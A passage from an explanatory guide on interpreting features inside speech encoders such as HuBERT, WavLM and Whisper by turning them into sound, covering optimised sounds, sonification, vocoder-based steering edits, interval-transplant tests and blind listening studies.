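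The sounds are often noisy, probably for several reasons. The encoder was trained only on real recordings, so its training doesn't limit how a unit responds to sounds that no voice or object could make. These vastly outnumber natural sounds, and the program makes whichever changes raise the activation fastest. Deeper units also depend on more context, which gives the program more places to put meaningless detail.

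The settings that make the sounds cleaner also have side effects. Dividing by frequency makes a component at 4,000 hertz start out 20 times weaker than one at 200, which puts hisses such as "s" at a disadvantage. The preference for silence away from frame t is worse for studying timing. A unit that represents "the previous phone was strident" needs a hiss before frame t, but this setting penalizes sound there.

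A researcher can reduce the role of chance by generating ten sounds from ten different starting points and looking for what they share. If all ten contain a burst of high-frequency noise just before frame t, the feature probably responds to that burst. Differences between the sounds are more likely to be accidents of the search.

### Running a network backwards

The remaining methods turn the vectors inside the network back into sound. *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification* (Yadav, 2022) studies a convolutional network that recognises sound events such as alarms and music directly from the waveform. The network shortens its sequence by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group.

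To make one filter audible, Yadav runs a recording through the network and stores the position of each largest value. He then sets every other filter in that layer to zero and works back down through the layers. At each layer, he returns the values to their stored positions with zeros between them, removes negative values, and applies a transposed convolution. This uses the layer's own weights to spread each value back over the inputs that produced it. Finally, he scales the result to the loudness of the original recording. None of these steps needs training.

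The method preserves timing well. When Yadav shifted the input by 8,645 samples, the output shifted by exactly the same amount. When he shortened the sequence with strided convolutions instead, the timing was distorted and the sounds were much worse. This is likely to be a problem for wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, whose front ends consist of strided convolutions. Their transformer layers are a further obstacle, because self-attention has no fixed filter to reverse.

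In a network trained with labels, Yadav found recognisable sounds in layers 3 to 7, including a dentist's drill and a buzzing insect, but mostly high-frequency noise in layers 8 to 11. A network of the same design, trained without labels, produced recognisable sounds even in layers 7 to 11, including news presenters and a rapper without the backing music. Both networks have the same depth, so distance from the input can't fully explain the noise. The deep layers of the network trained with labels may encode cues that help with recognition but that a person wouldn't hear as an event.

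Yadav also subtracted the extracted sounds from the recordings, and recognition became drastically worse. This suggests that the sounds matter to the network, though removing an equal amount of other sound might also hurt recognition. Because the stored positions come from the recording, the output would keep some of its rhythm even if the filters had learned nothing. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show how much rhythm remains.

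### Trained decoders and vocoders

Training a separate network to turn the vectors into sound works with nearly any encoder. Yadav describes how Li and colleagues (2020) trained a small decoder network to rebuild a speech recogniser's input spectrogram from a single layer's vectors, then used a standard algorithm to turn the spectrogram into sound. Each layer needs its own decoder. The sound reflects everything the decoder can recover from the vectors, so to isolate one feature, a researcher has to change it and listen for the difference.

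Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, did something similar with networks that compress sound and already have a decoder. They trained SAEs on the compressed vectors, then trained linear classifiers to read pitch, loudness and brightness from the SAE features. When they added a classifier's weights for a note such as a high C to the features and decoded the result, a recording of a chord shifted towards that note and its other properties stayed mostly unchanged. They had to keep the features' overall size constant to avoid artefacts. The classifiers were right 75 to 87 per cent of the time for pitch but only 17 to 46 per cent for brightness, so a change in brightness is harder to trace to particular features. Each edit also changes many SAE features at once.

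HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper's encoder have no such decoder. For WavLM, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that produces a sound wave from a sequence of vectors. They then took the direction v for a property such as voicing, again a difference between two averages, and added it to the frames of a single phone:

new vector for frame t = old vector + λ × v, for the frames of the phone only

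The number λ sets the strength of the edit and can be negative. The edits were applied to 3,000 utterances with λ between −5 and 5, and the edited phone was measured in the resulting sound. For all eight properties, the measurements changed gradually and in the direction that phonetics predicts. For example, adding more of the nasal direction to a "b" weakened its burst and introduced a low murmur.

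These directions come from averages over whole phones. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) recommends using the central frame instead, because arithmetic on phones is more reliable with that frame. A direction built from averages may also carry some properties of the neighbouring phones into the edited sound.

### The feature's part and the decoder's part

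When an edited "b" sounds nasal, the direction has changed something, but the vocoder produces the sound the listener hears. Because it was trained on natural speech, it may turn any roughly nasal vector into a convincing "m". Choi and colleagues used only one vocoder for each set of recordings and acknowledge that the vocoder may cause some of the effects.

One example suggests that the vocoder isn't limited to familiar English sounds. Adding lip rounding to an "ee" produced the vowel in French "tu", which English lacks. All of the vowel's resonances fell, as they do when a person rounds their lips.

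The timing of the changes is harder to interpret. As Choi and colleagues strengthened the voicing direction, the vocal cords began vibrating earlier, eventually during the closure of the "b". They take such effects as evidence that the vectors encode the order of events within a phone. But they added the same v to every frame of the phone, so v itself contains no information about order. The earlier onset must come from how v combines with the different vectors already in those frames, or from the vocoder, and a listener can't tell which.

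The neighbouring frames may also interfere with the edit. WavLM's frames carry information about the next phone, and Choi and colleagues changed only the frames within the edited phone. If they make a "p" voiced, the frames of the vowel before it still encode the next phone as voiceless. The vocoder then receives conflicting information, which may cause an odd sound at the boundary.

For an SAE feature, a researcher can use its dictionary direction in place of v and compare four versions of the same recording:

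1. The original sound.
2. The sound decoded from unedited vectors. Any difference from the original is the decoder's error.
3. The sound decoded after adding the feature's direction. Its difference from version 2 is the effect of the edit.
4. The sound decoded after adding a random direction of the same length. If this changes the phone just as much, the effect isn't specific to the feature.

A second decoder, trained on different speech, provides a further check. If both make the "b" nasal but only one adds a hum, the hum probably comes from that decoder. It also helps to run version 3 through the encoder again. The feature's activation should rise compared with version 2. If it doesn't, the sound isn't a good example of what the feature responds to, even if it sounds natural.

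### Playing the interval somewhere else

Each of these methods produces a claim that some stretch of sound makes the feature respond. A researcher can test that claim by moving the stretch elsewhere. For the feature that follows "sh", the researcher cuts the 148 milliseconds out of "she" and runs the encoder on them alone, with silence around them, and in place of a consonant in another sentence. A fourth version keeps the original sentence but replaces the "sh" with a different sound of the same length.

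| Alone or in silence | In another sentence | Original sentence, interval replaced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Inactive | The interval is enough |
| Inactive | Active | Inactive | The feature needs the interval with speech around it |
| Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | It needs the interval and particular neighbours |
| Inactive | Inactive | Active | It responds to something outside the interval |

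The last row would reveal the feature for "the previous phone was strident", which a listener might mistake for one that responds to the vowel of "she". The vowel doesn't activate the feature when placed in silence or after a "t", and the feature stays active when another vowel replaces the one in "she". If the researcher moves the "sh" along with the vowel, the feature becomes active again.

When the interval is moved, it should start at the same position relative to the 320-sample grid, or its frames will contain slightly different samples. Fading its edges over a few milliseconds avoids clicks, and its loudness should match the new sentence. In HuBERT, a 148-millisecond interval on its own gives only seven frames, and the base model normalises its first layer over that short clip, so the interval surrounded by silence is a better guide than the interval alone. In Whisper, the two versions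 are nearly the same because the program pads every clip with silence.

An artificial edit can also switch a feature off because the edited audio sounds odd. To allow for this, the researcher should move other phones of the same length in the same way, and repeat the test with perhaps 50 occurrences of each. If the feature is active for 40 of 50 moved "sh" sounds and 2 of 50 moved "s" sounds, it is a good match for "sh" even though it was inactive for ten of them.

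Sounds made by optimisation need a stricter test. The program has already ensured that they excite the unit in silence, so the researcher learns something only by placing them in a new sentence. If the unit stays inactive there, the sound worked only in the conditions the program created for it.

### Blind labels and middling clips

Researchers who choose the clips, listen to them and name the feature may hear what they expect. Listeners who don't know the proposed label, or how active the feature was, give better evidence. The clips should also cover the whole range of activation. For example, a feature might have 100 strongly active frames, all in "sh", and 900 weaker ones, of which 40 per cent are in "sh" and the rest in "ch" or "j". Anyone who heard only the top clips would call it a feature for "sh", although only 460 of its 1,000 active frames are in "sh".

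The number of clips also affects whether a listener hears a second sound that activates the feature. If that sound makes up a share p of the feature's active frames, the chance of hearing it at least once in n randomly chosen clips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1, the chance is 34 per cent with four clips and 88 per cent with twenty, and reaching 95 per cent takes 29 clips. The clips should come from different recordings, because neighbouring frames of one "ch" would count as a single example.

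Faisal and colleagues had experts listen to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts, describe them in their own words, and rate the automatic names. The names averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 when the same method used the model's original units instead of SAE features. The experts' own descriptions also agreed closely with the automatic names. But the experts heard only the top clips, so their ratings don't show whether a name also fits when the feature is weakly active.

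To test whether a speech feature responds to "sh", a researcher could divide its activations into five bands from weak to strong and draw 20 clips from each, plus 20 where the feature is inactive. Listeners hear all 120 in random order and write down the sound in the middle of each. Averaging the share of "sh" answers across the five bands, weighted by the number of active frames in each, estimates how often "sh" is present when the feature is active. The inactive clips show how often listeners write "sh" when the feature is off.

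A second group of listeners can test the finished label. They hear pairs of clips matched for speaker and length, one with the feature active and one without, and choose the clip that fits the label better. Someone guessing would get 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2 per cent of the time. If listeners do well on pairs from the top band but no better than chance on pairs from the middle band, the label describes only the feature's strongest responses.
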